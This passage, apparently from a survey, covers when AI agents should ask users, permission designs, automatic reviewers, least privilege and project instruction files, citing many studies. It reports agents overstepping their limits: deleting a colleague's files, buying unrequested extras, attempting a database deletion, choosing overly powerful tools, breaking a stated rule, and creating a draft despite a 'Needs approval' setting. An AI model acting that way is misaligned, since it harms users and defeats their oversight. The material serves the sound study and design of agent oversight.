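Instead of asking, an agent can often limit the loss from a mistake by doing the reversible part of the job first. In DelegationBench's clean-up example, the agent could move the thumbnail to the Trash, where the user can restore it for 30 days. If this reduces the loss from 30 minutes to 3, then at a 10% risk of a mistake, a question would save only 0.24 minutes on average, less than the two minutes the interruption takes. Horvitz similarly recommended "doing less" but doing it correctly. When LookOut could not determine which day a message referred to, it opened the calendar at the right week and left the rest to the user.

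The agent can also state its assumption and carry on. *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (2026) proposes an agent that compares the value of asking with the value of acting and possibly being corrected. Earlier work on multi-turn clarification had neglected corrections as a way to learn what the user wants. If the user is watching and the action is easy to undo, the agent may learn as much from a correction as from an answer. Relying on corrections doesn't work for an email the agent has already sent, or for an assumption deep in a report that nobody reads for days.

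If the agent has to ask, it can propose an interpretation for the user to confirm. "I'll archive newsletters older than a month and leave everything else. OK?" takes less effort to answer than "What would you like me to archive?" But the user may agree to a sensible-sounding proposal without noticing what it leaves out.

### Judging an action and taking it

Pochampally's October 2026 benchmark tests whether models can tell when to act and when to ask. It has 156 short scenarios about files, calendars, messages, purchases, publishing and code. Each includes the user's instruction, some context and a proposed action. The model must choose to act, ask for permission, request a missing fact or refuse.

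Ninety-six of the scenarios form 48 matched pairs, each meant to differ in only one feature. Twelve pairs vary the scope of the instruction, twelve the stakes, twelve whether the action can be undone, and twelve whether other people will see the result. In one scope pair, the proposed action is to move a meeting to three o'clock. The user has either asked for exactly that or said "Review my calendar for conflicts tomorrow and tell me what you find." The other 60 scenarios are checks, such as paraphrases and cases that deliberately omit a fact. Ten models from five families judged every scenario five times.

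Three computer-science students labelled the scenarios independently and often disagreed. Their agreement on Krippendorff's alpha, a scale on which 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce, was .543 on whether the agent should act at all and .437 on which of the four responses was right. Pochampally compared the models with the majority labels for the 149 scenarios on which at least two students agreed. These labels are a useful reference point, but the students disagreed too often for the labels to be treated as correct answers. In one of two borderline scenarios about cleaning up an inbox, for example, most students would have let the agent act, while the models chose to act in only 36% of trials and to ask for permission in 54%.

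The benchmark's main purpose is to show that a model's agreement with human labels is a weak predictor of how it will behave. Pochampally describes three gaps.

**Responsiveness.** A model can agree with the annotators without responding to the features that matter. Pochampally showed this with a simple rule that looks for certain words, such as those that suggest risk. The rule agreed with the annotators on 69.1% of scenarios, more often than eight of the ten models, but its decision changed in only 9 of the 48 pairs (18.8%). The models responded as intended in 45.8% to 70.8% of pairs. Pochampally wrote the rule as a deliberate counterexample after seeing the scenarios, so the result does not show that a word list would work elsewhere. Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite had a similar weakness. It agreed with the annotators more than any other model, at 73.4%, but raising the stakes did not change how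 often it chose to act.

The same model can answer a question differently when the format changes. Pochampally presented 48 scenarios in five equivalent ways, for instance with the options in another order or as a written policy. How often the model chose to act varied by at most 4.2 percentage points for Claude Opus 4.8, but by up to 52.5 points for GPT-OSS-20B.

**Judgment to action.** Models ask less when they do the work themselves. Pochampally turned 48 of the scenarios into tasks with 15 simulated tools and no longer showed the proposed action. The agent could always ask the user a question. Every model did so less often than it had chosen to ask for permission when judging:

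| Model | Asked when judging | Asked when acting |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 47.5% | 4.2% |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 40.0% | 6.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 32.5% | 20.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 23.3% | 16.3% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 19.2% | 15.8% |

The cause is unclear, because several things changed at once. When judging, the model reads a list of options that includes asking for permission, but when acting, it has to come up with an action on its own and reads nothing about permission. Some agents may also have chosen a milder action that needed no approval. Whatever the cause, a user who describes a situation to a model and asks "Would you check with me first?" can't rely on the answer.

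In the matched pairs, the models' rate of acting fell by 78.3 to 100 percentage points when the instruction no longer asked for the proposed action, while the annotators' votes for acting fell only from 80.6% to 52.8%. As judges, the models therefore read requests more narrowly than the annotators did. Making an action irreversible lowered the models' rate of acting by 16.7 to 63.3 points, and raising the stakes lowered it by 0 to 65.0 points. Visibility to other people made almost no difference. The results for stakes and reversibility are uncertain because 13 of the 24 pairs testing them accidentally changed something else too. In the pairs without this flaw, the effect of higher stakes shrank from 41.7 to 12.0 points for GPT-5.6 Sol but grew from 65.0 to 100 points for Claude Opus 4.8.

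The uncertainty about when to ask nearly disappeared once the rules were explicit. Pochampally gave three models a written policy that settled each case. Their accuracy, averaged between cases that called for acting and cases that called for asking, was 97.3% to 100%. All six errors were unnecessary questions. The models also made no mistakes on 17 decisions adapted from τ-bench's shop tasks, which they carried out with working tools.

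These were single decisions with the rule close at hand. Replit's agent also had an explicit rule, but broke it days into a project. Still, the annotators disagreed so much that a user can't expect an agent to guess which actions need approval, and a sentence such as "Ask before you delete anything permanently" takes little effort to write.

### How often agents ask during long tasks

Early coding agents hardly ever asked questions. *Ambig-SWE* (Vijayvargiya, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) tested agents on 500 programming tasks from SWE-bench Verified, each based on a problem reported in a real software project. GPT-4o shortened the reports, leaving out important details. Agents worked from the full report, the short version alone, or the short version with a simulated user who had the full report and could answer questions. Unless the prompt told them to ask, the agents almost never did, even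 when the report was severely incomplete.

Every model solved more of the shortened tasks when it had to ask questions. Claude Sonnet 4's success rate was 89% of what it achieved with the full reports. It read the code first, then asked roughly four questions per task, mostly about behaviour it couldn't learn from the code. Qwen 3 Coder asked roughly six, some of which it could have answered by reading the code, and learned only slightly more than Claude did.

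Knowing when to ask was harder. In another experiment, the agents received a mixture of full and shortened reports and could decide whether to ask questions. With a prompt that strongly encouraged questions, Claude Sonnet 4 correctly chose whether to ask in 89% of cases. Qwen 3 Coder, which was about as good at programming, never asked, so it was right half the time.

Training can change when an agent asks questions. In *The Quest of User-Effective AI Agents* (2025), Zhou and Sun trained an open model with 36 billion parameters, rewarding it for finishing the task, asking necessary questions that were easy to answer, and respecting the user's preferences. Afterwards it asked questions in 100% of vague programming tasks and only 6% of precise ones. When they rewarded only success, the model increasingly asked questions that took the user a lot of effort to answer, handing over work it could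 have done itself.

By early 2026 some models asked very often. Pu, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *LHAW*, studied long tasks, in which an agent may take dozens or hundreds of steps and each interruption holds up the work. A language model split each task description into pieces of information and scored them on how much the task depended on them and how easily an agent could guess them. The priority of a piece was

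criticality × (1 − guessability)

This ranking resembles the first part of the value-of-asking formula, since a piece of information ranks highest when an agent will probably get it wrong and the error will matter. The researchers then removed one or two pieces from each task and ran agents on the result. The missing information was critical if the agents always failed and harmless if they still reliably succeeded. In the remaining cases, the outcome varied from run to run. The final benchmark has 285 incomplete tasks from three existing benchmarks. The agents could question a simulated user who knew what was missing.

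The following table covers three of the models on two of the benchmarks. MCP-Atlas tests the use of many different tools, and SWE-Bench Pro tests programming. A task counts as solved if the agent succeeds in at least one of three attempts.

| Benchmark and model | Runs with a question | Solved, complete task | Solved, incomplete, no user | Solved, incomplete, with user |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MCP-Atlas, GPT-5.2 | 97% | 100% | 42% | 74% |
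| MCP-Atlas, Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 73% | 87% | 39% | 71% |
| MCP-Atlas, Gemini 3 Flash | 50% | 93% | 44% | 65% |
| SWE-Bench Pro, GPT-5.2 | 81% | 88% | 69% | 91% |
| SWE-Bench Pro, Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 11% | 96% | 79% | 79% |
| SWE-Bench Pro, Gemini 3 Flash | 0% | 87% | 73% | 72% |

On MCP-Atlas, GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 both gained 32 percentage points when they could ask a user questions, but GPT-5.2 asked far more of them. On the programming tasks, Sonnet hardly asked and gained nothing, although GPT-5.2's result suggests that the user's answers would have helped. How often a model asks therefore depends on the kind of work, and a user who has seen an agent ask sensible questions about spreadsheets can't assume it will do the same with code.

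Pu and colleagues also told Claude Sonnet 4.5 either that the user was sitting beside it and waiting to answer, or that the user was a busy executive whom it should interrupt only to prevent a factual failure. Over 300 runs, it asked 266 questions in the first case and 124 in the second. Its score for partial progress rose by 25.6 points with the waiting user and by 16.7 with the executive. The agent therefore got most of the benefit with fewer than half the questions, and asking 142 more added about 9 points. A sentence about how busy the user is can evidently change how selective an agent is about asking questions.

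The agents' questions were often poor. A language model reviewed them and found that the most common fault was packing several questions into one. It also judged that GPT-5.2 asked too much in 38% of the runs where it asked anything. Agents sometimes did worse when the task used a vague phrase such as "the file" than when it didn't mention a file, because the vague phrase led them to a confident wrong guess, while a complete gap was easier to notice.

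These gains are larger than most users would see. Pu and colleagues deliberately chose many tasks that agents could not solve without the missing information, and their simulated user always had it.

### When the user has no answer

Real users often can't answer the agent's question, which lowers h, the chance in the formula that the answer prevents the mistake. Sometimes the agent asks the wrong person. In *Ambig-SWE*, DeepSeek-v2 asked for programming details that someone reporting a bug would be unlikely to know. A more serious objection to asking is that users may not have formed a preference yet.

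*Beyond expert users* (Saracay, Schmidt and Guestrin, 2026) makes this objection and proposes a model of the user called CoPref. The model assumes that people form many of their preferences during the conversation, and it sorts features into three categories borrowed from economics. Search features, such as the price of a sweater, are those for which people can state their preferences when asked. Experience features, such as the neckline, are those they can judge only when they see examples. Credence features are those they can judge only after an explanation. For instance, few shoppers can say whether they prefer viscose or lyocell until somebody explains the difference.

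To check these assumptions, the researchers asked 25 people to imagine buying a sweater with the help of an AI agent. For each of ten features, people could state a preference, ask for examples or ask for an explanation. Nobody could state a preference for all ten features without help, and 44% of the participants needed both examples and explanations. People stated a preference in 85% of cases after seeing examples and in 75% after getting an explanation. They often differed in what help, if any, they needed with the same feature. The study counted any written preference as a success, so it doesn't show whether people would have kept to their preferences when paying for a sweater.

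Saracay and colleagues then built a benchmark, CoShop, around simulated shoppers of this kind. Each shopper is based on the records of a real customer or reviewer of clothes, films or books, and the target is the last item that person bought or rated highly. The agent has up to five turns of conversation, searches a catalogue and recommends five items. The shopper then picks one, using only the preferences they have formed by then. An agent can therefore recommend the right sweater and still fail, because the shopper may not know enough to recognise it.

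When Claude Sonnet 4.6 received all of a shopper's preferences at the start, it found the target in 94.3% of cases. When it had to ask a simulated shopper for them, the pair succeeded in 27.6%. No model exceeded 56% with these shoppers in any of the three product areas. GPT-5.2 was also tested with shoppers who could answer every question directly, and its success rate was 57.0%, compared with 27.7% for shoppers who sometimes needed examples or explanations. The difference of about 29 points is a fair estimate of how much the success rate falls when an agent treats users as experts. Much of the remaining loss occurred because the agent did not ask for enough of the preferences in five turns, even though the shopper could have provided them all.

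The models asked many questions and showed examples, but none explained technical features unprompted. In a fifth of its questions, GPT-5.2 asked shoppers to confirm something they had already said. When the researchers replaced GPT-4.1-mini's descriptions of example items with complete ones, its average success rate rose from 36% to 46%.

CoShop probably exaggerates the problem by accepting only one item as correct, when a real shopper might be happy with several. The researchers also inferred from purchase records which features each shopper could talk about, which is a rough substitute for asking them. *AcCoRD* (2026) simulates less straightforward shoppers. Some want a product that doesn't exist and have to settle for something else, some have only weak preferences, and some care about unusual options that they would be unlikely to think of on their own.

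The idea also applies to agents that do other work. A mailbox owner may be unable to answer "Which newsletters do you still want?" but can easily sort a list of ten. Many people would say yes to "May I set retention to 30 days?" without realising that this deletes older mail. The agent would then have permission for a deletion the user had not really decided on, so it should first explain what would be deleted.

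### Users who want to be consulted more or less often

Even users who can answer differ in how many questions they will put up with. *PrefIx* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes 14 ways people's preferences about working with an agent can vary, including how often it should ask for confirmation, how much of its work it should show and how it should handle errors. Each has two or three settings, for a total of 31. A language model played users who each had one of these preferences and revealed it only indirectly, through the way they talked.

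Four models did the same tasks with either generic instructions or a record of earlier interaction that hinted at the user's preferences, along with an instruction to infer them. Language models then rated the conversations from 1 to 5. With the record and the instruction to infer preferences, ratings of the user's experience rose by 7.6% on average, and ratings of how well the agent matched the user's preferences rose by 18.5%, from 3.28 to 3.88. The second increase ranged from 4.1% for Kimi K2 to 32.2% for Gemini 3 Flash. The agents also completed their tool calls slightly more accurately, so adapting to the user did not generally make their work worse.

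The users in these conversations were simulated, and the four models being tested also judged the conversations. Individual judges were unreliable, but their combined ratings were much more consistent. Five volunteers who rated 20 of the conversations broadly agreed with the models' ratings (correlations between 0.52 and 0.78). The experiment therefore shows that models can pick up hints about how someone likes to work, but not how much happier real people would be after a month with such an agent. Each simulated user also had only one preference, while a real person may want both few questions and close control.

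A person's tolerance for questions affects c, the burden of interrupting them, but not L, the harm from a mistake. If a user gets irritated when an agent asks before filing each newsletter, the agent can reasonably conclude that it should stop asking about newsletters, but not that the user would be happy for it to empty the archive without asking.

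## Permissions and limits set in advance

A user who is tired of questions about newsletters can answer some of them before the agent starts. The user can put an instruction in the prompt, but it works only while it is in the model's context and the model follows it, as Summer Yue found out. A permission is a setting outside the model. The harness checks each tool call against it before running the call, so the permission still applies after a long conversation has pushed the user's instructions out of the model's context.

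### One email under three designs

Suppose a user types, "Reply to the dinner invitation and say I'm coming." The agent reads the invitation, writes a two-line reply and calls the mail tool to send it. What happens next depends on how the system is designed.

With per-action approval, the harness pauses and shows the user the recipient and the reply, with buttons to allow or deny it. The harness then sends the reply or notifies the agent that the user refused.

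With automatic review, a second model approves or blocks the agent's actions in the user's place. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, from March 2026, describes how this works in its coding agent, Claude Code. Actions that change nothing, such as reading a file, skip the review. For riskier ones, the reviewing model reads the user's messages and the agent's tool calls and makes a quick yes-or-no decision that leans towards blocking. If it decides to block, it looks at the same material again and reasons in writing before making a final decision. It is instructed to treat anything the agent chose on its own as unauthorised until the user says otherwise. This user asked for the reply, so the reviewer should let it through without disturbing her.

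The user sets rules in advance by choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for each type of action. When the agent tries to send a reply, the harness identifies the call as sending a message, looks up the rule for messages, and then either sends the reply, asks the user or refuses.

Suppose the invitation came through a mailing list, so the reply will go to 60 people, and the agent has added that the user is coming straight from a hospital appointment. Nobody considered this case when writing the request, the reviewing model's instructions or the rules. Per-action approval shows the message to the user, the only person sure to notice the problem, provided that the prompt includes the address and she reads it. The reviewing model might flag the message because she never asked to tell 60 people about the hospital, or might approve it as part of "reply to the invitation". If it approves the message,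 she may first learn what was sent from another guest. A rule about messages doesn't distinguish between the two versions of the reply. Both are sent under "allow" and blocked under "never", while "ask" requires her approval, as in the first design.

Choi and colleagues define a gap in terms of a policy that answers "permit" or "deny" for every action. Someone who chooses a third answer, "ask", postpones the decision.

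Many products combine these designs. In Amazon's coding agent, Kiro, the user's rules apply first, and a second model reviews whatever they don't cover and prompts the user when it is unsure (Giri and Raina, 2026, *Introducing “Approve for me” in Kiro*). Michael and Roesner (2026), in *How Agents Ask for Permission*, tested five commercial agents in May and June 2026 and found that users often had to choose between constant prompts and an automatic review they could barely see or control. The Claude chatbot offered the settings "Always allow", "Needs approval" and "Blocked". Under "Needs approval", it created an email draft without asking, and later explained that it had inferred permission from the request. A draft does little harm, but a user who picked that setting would expect to be asked first.

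### What a 93% approval rate means

According to Anthropic, users of Claude Code approved 93% of its permission prompts. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that the figure was 97% by August 2026. Giri and Raina report 97.1% for a week of Kiro's command-line sessions.

These rates alone don't show that anyone was careless, because a perfectly attentive user would approve 97 of every 100 proposed actions if 97 were harmless. To test whether users stop the harmful ones, Anthropic had a research firm recruit 1,053 paid testers for a coding study. During each session, the software replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of the testers refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Auto mode blocked 89% of the same commands.

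According to the formula for when to ask, if the risk of a mistake is 5% and the user's answer has an 80% chance of preventing it, a two-minute interruption is worthwhile only if the mistake would waste more than 50 minutes. If the answer has only a 13.6% chance of preventing the mistake, that threshold rises to almost five hours.

Anthropic published the comparison to justify making auto mode the default, and several features of the experiment favour auto mode. The testers had no code of their own to lose, and clearly dangerous commands are the easiest for a reviewing model to catch. Anthropic's earlier test used 52 risky actions from its employees' real sessions, in which the agent had gone beyond what the user wanted. Automatic review missed 17% of those and wrongly blocked 0.4% of ordinary actions. Anthropic calls auto mode a possible step backwards for someone who reads every prompt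 carefully, and still recommends human review for high-stakes changes to live systems.

Few people seem to keep reading permission requests carefully for long. Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed 115 more, 107 of whom answered the questions about permissions. Of these, 47.7% said they read requests carefully, 33.6% said they skimmed them, and 20.6% said they approved by default. A third said they had become less careful over time. One interviewee complained that "every 10 seconds I have to click something". Salerno and colleagues conclude that a system should not treat repeated approval as a lasting preference, because it may only reflect fatigue or a deadline.

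Permission prompts are partly to blame. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents damaging files and found that problems with user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80, the user had switched on automatic approval, and in 31, the prompt showed a command without explaining what it would do to the files. Some reports fall into both groups. Claude Code's users reject 39% of the plans it presents for approval, compared with 3% of individual permission requests. A plan is easier to judge than a line of code, which may explain the difference, though an agent's plans may also be worse than its commands.

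### Letting people write their own rules

Rules could reduce the number of prompts and leave the user in charge. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) tested this in August 2026 with 113 people living in the United States who don't work in software. Each participant supervised a simulated assistant through the same scripted day, in which it sorted their inbox and calendar, got them to the airport and finished their travel plans.

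The day had 18 actions. Eleven were necessary for what the user had asked, such as booking a $35 ride to the airport. The other seven were overreach, meaning that they went beyond the assigned task:

- calling the airport to confirm the flight
- adding $12 travel insurance
- permanently deleting an old work timesheet
- reading recent bank transactions
- posting publicly that the user was travelling
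- buying a $25 airport lounge pass
- reading private messages

In the first group, 34 people approved or denied every action. In the second, 44 people decided only on actions that a model, Claude Sonnet 5, had not already let through. The model had judged each action before the study began, letting eight through and leaving ten actions, including all seven cases of overreach, to the participant. The 35 people in the third group first chose "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four categories: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting something, and accessing private information. Five actions fell into none of these categories and ran automatically.

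| | Approving each action | Automatic review | Own rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompts per person | 18.0 | 10.0 | 10.9 |
| Total time spent on decisions | 142 seconds | 120 seconds | 129 seconds |
| Overreach blocked | 59.6% | 53.9% | 39.6% |
| Overreach approved when prompted | 40.3% | 46.1% | 66.8% |

After statistical adjustment, the group with its own rules blocked 20.1 percentage points less overreach than the group that approved each action, and 14.5 points less than the group with automatic review. Only the first difference remained statistically significant after Yan corrected for multiple comparisons. All three groups completed most of the necessary actions and felt about equally in control.

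The rules did little because most of them left the decision to the participant. Participants chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, "never" for 16 and "allow" for 10. Of the 148 overreach actions that went ahead under these rules, participants approved 133 by hand, and 15 ran automatically under an "allow" rule. The automatic review had also sent every overreach action to a person, so the comparison between the two groups mostly reflects what people approved when asked.

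Not every approval was a mistake. Nearly everyone let the assistant call the airport, and many were probably glad it did. Once a user knowingly agrees to an action, it is no longer unauthorised in the ordinary sense, even if it was outside the original task. But all participants had answered questions about similar situations before the simulated day began, and some approvals contradicted those answers. In the group with its own rules, 56 of the overreach actions that led to a prompt were of a kind the participant had said the assistant should never take, and participants approved 24 of them.

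It is unclear why this group approved more. Selection explains part of the difference, since people who wanted to refuse a whole category could choose "never" and then saw no prompts about it. Selection can't explain all of it, because the group also let through more overreach in total. People may have felt that their rules had already filtered out the worst requests, but they were not asked for their reasons.

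A scripted day is good for comparing how people respond to the same actions described in the same words, but it can't show what they would approve with their own money and messages. Because there was no second day, Yan's study also can't show whether people would tighten a rule after an unpleasant surprise. The design probably makes per-action approval look better than it would in longer use, since nobody saw more than 18 prompts and Anthropic's testers did worst after 50. The three designs differed in several ways at once, so the results don't show that writing rules makes people less careful. Yan also assigned some later participants only to the rules group, to bring its size closer to the others, but the main result was similar without them.

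In the study, Yan had decided beforehand which category each action belonged to. A real product has to categorize actions automatically. Yan built a program that uses a language model to sort tools into categories, and tested it on 120 tools that people had labelled. A simulated "never" rule failed to stop 14% of the tools it should have covered and stopped 4% that it should have left alone.

### Adding one sentence of scope

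Rules can work much better when they are specific. *Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents* (Yang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) studied automatic review in Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex and Alibaba's Qwen Code. Each agent worked on 128 operations tasks, such as cancelling jobs and deleting old files, and the researchers recorded every action that went to the reviewing model. The benchmark's answer key determined which actions were out of scope.

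With the original requests, the reviewers approved 54% of out-of-scope actions in Claude Code, 80% in Qwen Code and 93% in Codex. They also blocked 10% to 37% of authorised actions. The reviewers showed no clear evidence of being able to tell authorised actions from out-of-scope ones on these tasks.

These rates are far worse than the 17% in Anthropic's own test, probably because the tasks were deliberately ambiguous. In one task, a user asks the agent to delete old experiment files for a range of tickets. Under the answer key, the agent may delete only the user's own files, but the user doesn't say so. The agent proposes to delete a colleague's files, and the reviewer approves. Of the 143 out-of-scope actions in the study, 132 broke rules that were not in the request or in anything the agent's tools had returned.

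A stronger reviewing model made little difference in Codex and Qwen Code. In Claude Code, it let fewer out-of-scope actions through, but only because it gave no final verdict, which the harness treats as a block. As a result, it also blocked far more legitimate work. Giving the reviewer more facts didn't help overall either. For example, looking up a file's owner can show that the file belongs to a colleague, but not whether the user may delete it.

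Yang, Zhou and colleagues then added a sentence to each request that stated its scope. For the old files, the sentence limited deletion to those in the development environment that belonged to the user, alex, and to a particular part of the software. When the reviewers judged the same actions again, wrong approvals fell from 67–92% to 8–26%, and wrongly blocked actions fell from 10–42% to 2–3%. (The starting rates differ from the earlier ones because the reviewers did not always make the same decision twice.) Additional facts became useful once the scope was clear. In a separate test with nine models, the added sentence lowered the average rate of wrong approvals from 58% to 9%, and adding the tools' outputs lowered it to 2%.

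Stating the scope helped the agents even more than it helped the reviewers. When all three agents started the 128 tasks afresh with the scope stated, they proposed no out-of-scope action in any of the 384 runs. Without that statement, 91 runs had ended with out-of-scope changes. The share of tasks whose outcome exactly matched the answer key rose from 25% to 94% for Claude Code and from 34% to 99% for Codex. Similarly, Qu and colleagues found that agents overstepped less when the scope was stated, and Pochampally's models made near-perfect decisions under explicit rules.

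These results show what a perfect scope statement can do. The researchers derived each statement from the answer key, so it contained every restriction that mattered and no wrong ones. They did not test the partly correct statement that a hurried user might write.

### Who can write the limits

The researchers who wrote the scope sentences dealt with one task at a time and knew which objects the agent was allowed to touch. Yan's participants, by contrast, had to set rules for a day they had not seen yet, in categories that mixed wanted and unwanted actions. "Never spend money" would have prevented the lounge pass but also the airport ride, so "ask" was a sensible choice. Private information was the exception, because both actions of that kind were overreach. "Never" would not have blocked any wanted action there, but the participants couldn't know this, and 23 of 35 chose "ask".

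Experienced users often have the opposite problem of permitting far more in advance than they need. By June 2026, about half of the active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a rule that let some commands run without a permission prompt. According to Anthropic, many of these rules were broad enough to allow almost any command. Users presumably write broad rules because they end the interruptions faster.

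A limit for a single task may be easier to commit to than a standing rule, because the user knows what the task is for. Alex could have written "only my own files", but he might not have thought to, because it was obvious to him. The people who run the shared system are better placed to write that limit once for everyone, because they see the same mistake affect many users. They can't do this for a private mailbox, because only the owner knows which messages matter.

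### The case for narrow permissions

Least privilege, an older principle of computer security, avoids some of this difficulty by giving a program only the access its task requires. *Stop treating AI agents like mind readers* (Voloshin, 2026), an opinion piece by the head of a company that sells AI-integration services, explains the principle with an "intern test". An intern asked to summarise jewellery trends doesn't need the client list or the authority to sign contracts, and neither does an agent given the same task.

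The main argument for narrow permissions is that they don't depend on the agent guessing correctly. Yue's agent needed only read access to suggest what to delete, and with only that access it couldn't have deleted anything, even if it lost her instruction. If the token that Jer Crane's agent found had worked only for domain names, the agent's attempt to delete his database would have failed.

Agents don't reliably limit themselves to the privileges a task needs. *When Lower Privileges Suffice* (2026) let them choose between more and less powerful tools when the less powerful one was enough for the task. They commonly chose the more powerful tool, and did so more often after a temporary failure. Instructions in the prompt were only of limited help in that situation.

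For narrowing an agent's access, *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) considers not only which services the agent may use but also whether the current step needs a tool at all, which recipients or amounts the step may involve, how much data comes back, and what the agent may pass on to other agents. For instance, a mail agent could search the whole mailbox but write only to people in the user's contacts. This limit would have stopped the reply to the mailing list, unless the list was among the contacts.

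An agent can still take unwanted actions within narrow permissions. One of Salerno and colleagues' interviewees gave an agent access to a workspace and asked it to change one project. The agent also edited files in other projects, which its permissions allowed.

Tight limits also make agents less useful. In *Permission Denied*, Davidovich, Amar and colleagues (2026) ran 12 models on 89 command-line tasks, first without restrictions and then under strict limits modelled on those of large organisations. The agents could reach only approved internet addresses, write to only a few folders, and had no administrator rights. Their success rates fell by 7.1 to 18.3 percentage points, and the average cost per task rose by 16% to 167%. Seven tasks became impossible because they required something the limits forbade. On the others, agents often kept trying until they ran out of time, or finished with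 a wrong solution. Nobody had told the agents about the limits, so they discovered them only through errors. Success rates might fall less, and costs rise less, if agents knew the limits in advance.

Limits fitted to the task seem to reduce task completion much less. *Sapien* (2026) describes a system that generates a separate policy for each task. On one benchmark of 97 tasks, agents completed one to five fewer than they did without a policy. On another, they succeeded in 43 of 80 runs, compared with 45 without a policy. Some loss is hard to avoid because the person or program writing the policy may miss some legitimate ways to do the task. A generated policy can also be too loose. If the user doesn't specify whose files the agent may delete, the program writing the policy has to guess, just as the agent would.

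## How a correction becomes a lasting rule

Limits set in advance cover only what somebody foresaw. Users discover which other limits they need when the agent makes mistakes. A correction such as "Leave receipts alone" helps next week only if the agent reads it again then, and the simplest way to arrange that is to write the correction into a file.

### Instruction files

Coding agents look for a text file with a fixed name in the main folder of a project. Claude Code reads CLAUDE.md, and AGENTS.md is a shared format that several products support. The harness loads the file at the start of every session, so its contents serve as standing instructions.

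*What Open-Source Projects Tell Their Coding Agents* (Zarzycki, 2026) counted these files in October 2026. Of 22,854 popular and active projects on the code-sharing site GitHub, 26.3% had at least one of the two, as did 59.6% of the 89 most popular. The median project's instructions were 818 words long. On average, about half of the statements were rules, and the rest described the project or listed commands and references. Roughly half of the projects told the agent to verify its work before declaring it done. These figures are approximate because language models sorted the statements, and a human reviewer agreed with them on a statement's subject only 43% to 50% of the time.

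Some of the rules cover preferences that a model could not guess. For example, among files with rules about commit messages (the notes developers attach to each saved change), 7.4% forbid crediting the AI and 3.5% require it.

*Does the Agent's Map Match the Territory?* (Ghimire and Damian, 2026) summarises a survey of 99 practitioners by Cai and colleagues. The practitioners said they changed their rules mainly to correct the AI's errors, usually by adding another prohibition. Cai and colleagues also looked at 160 rule changes and found that the affected code followed the rules more often afterwards.

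### Why the files keep growing

People add rules far more often than they remove them. Chatlatanagulchai, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Agent READMEs*, read 100 edits to instruction files. Sixty-six edits added instructions, 32 reworded them, and at most 19 deleted any.

*Why Does CLAUDE.md Keep Growing?* (Chakrabarti, 2026) tracked 247,694 instructions through the histories of 1,867 projects. The number of instructions in a file more than tripled over its lifetime. Two thirds of the instructions that disappeared did so when somebody removed at least three quarters of the file at once in a rewrite. The files then grew again, faster than before.

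Chakrabarti's explanation is that maintainers forget why a rule is there. Adding a rule is easy, but deleting one may bring back the problem it solved. Testing each rule separately is not enough, because two rules may prevent the same mistake, which then returns only when both are removed. A maintainer who doesn't remember the reason for a rule would have to test every combination of rules to be sure it can be deleted safely, and a file with 39 rules, the median at the end of the study, has about 550 billion combinations.

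The paper turns this into a small model. Let ρ(a) be the chance that the maintainer can still recover the reason for a rule a commits after its addition, and s(a) the chance that a rule of that age is superfluous. A careful maintainer deletes a rule only if both conditions hold, so the chance of deletion at each commit is about

h(a) = ρ(a) × s(a), with ρ(a) = e^(−ba)

Fitting the data gives b = 0.222, so half of the reasons are lost after about three commits (ln 2 / 0.222 = 3.1) and about 89% after ten. The chance of deletion shrinks so quickly that, according to this fit, 74.5% of rules are never deleted. A project that adds four rules per commit keeps about three of them permanently and has roughly 300 after 100 commits, even if its needs never change.

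Older rules disappear more slowly than newer ones, but they would disappear faster if people deleted rules mainly for being out of date. This pattern fits forgetting better than the other explanations Chakrabarti tested, although a record of edits can't show what anyone remembered.

Chakrabarti therefore suggests recording the reason next to the rule. In an experiment, a language model had to reconstruct a set of hidden instructions from reports of what had gone wrong. In one version, it could attach a note to each instruction about the failure behind it. It could read these notes in later rounds of maintenance, but the model that did the tasks could not. After 51 rounds, prompts maintained without notes had 211.3% more instructions than the originals, and those with notes had 1.4% more. The notes didn't help the model discover more of the hidden requirements, however. Both kinds of prompt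 met 44.0% of them, about half as many as the original instructions did.

A smaller test used files from real projects. Agents met 42.1% of the tested instructions when the files were left alone, 44.2% after a model pruned them using reconstructed notes on the reasons for the instructions, and 37.6% after pruning without notes. Pruning helped only slightly with the notes and did harm without them. Few maintainers record their reasons. Zarzycki found no reason attached to 74.0% of directives, and Chakrabarti, presumably using a stricter definition, found the underlying reasoning for only 0.9% of instructions.

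### Whether the files improve results

Longer files have a drawback, since models follow each requirement less reliably when a prompt contains many. Gloaguen, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues (2026) tested whether the benefits outweigh this drawback in *Evaluating AGENTS.md*. They ran four combinations of coding agent and model on 300 tasks from popular Python projects without instruction files, and on 138 tasks from 12 lesser-known projects whose developers had written such files. The agents worked with no file, with a file generated by a language model, or, in the second group only, with the developers' file.

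Generated files lowered the success rate by 0.5% on the first set of tasks and 2% on the second, and raised costs by 20% and 23%. Developers' files raised the success rate by 2.4% and costs by up to 19%. None of these changes in the success rate was statistically significant, but the developers' files did significantly better than the generated ones.

The agents followed the instructions in the files. They used a tool called uv 1.6 times per task when the file mentioned it and almost never otherwise. They also ran more tests and read more of the code, which explains the extra cost. Project overviews did not help them find the relevant files sooner.

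This is good evidence against expecting an automatically generated file to improve code, but weaker evidence about corrections. Gloaguen and colleagues scored only whether the finished program passed its tests, so obeying a rule like "never credit the AI in a commit message" did not raise an agent's score. For the 138 newer tasks, they also had a model rewrite each description to be detailed and precise, which removed many of the gaps that an instruction file could have filled. They recommend using the files for unusual conventions that an agent could not find elsewhere in the project.

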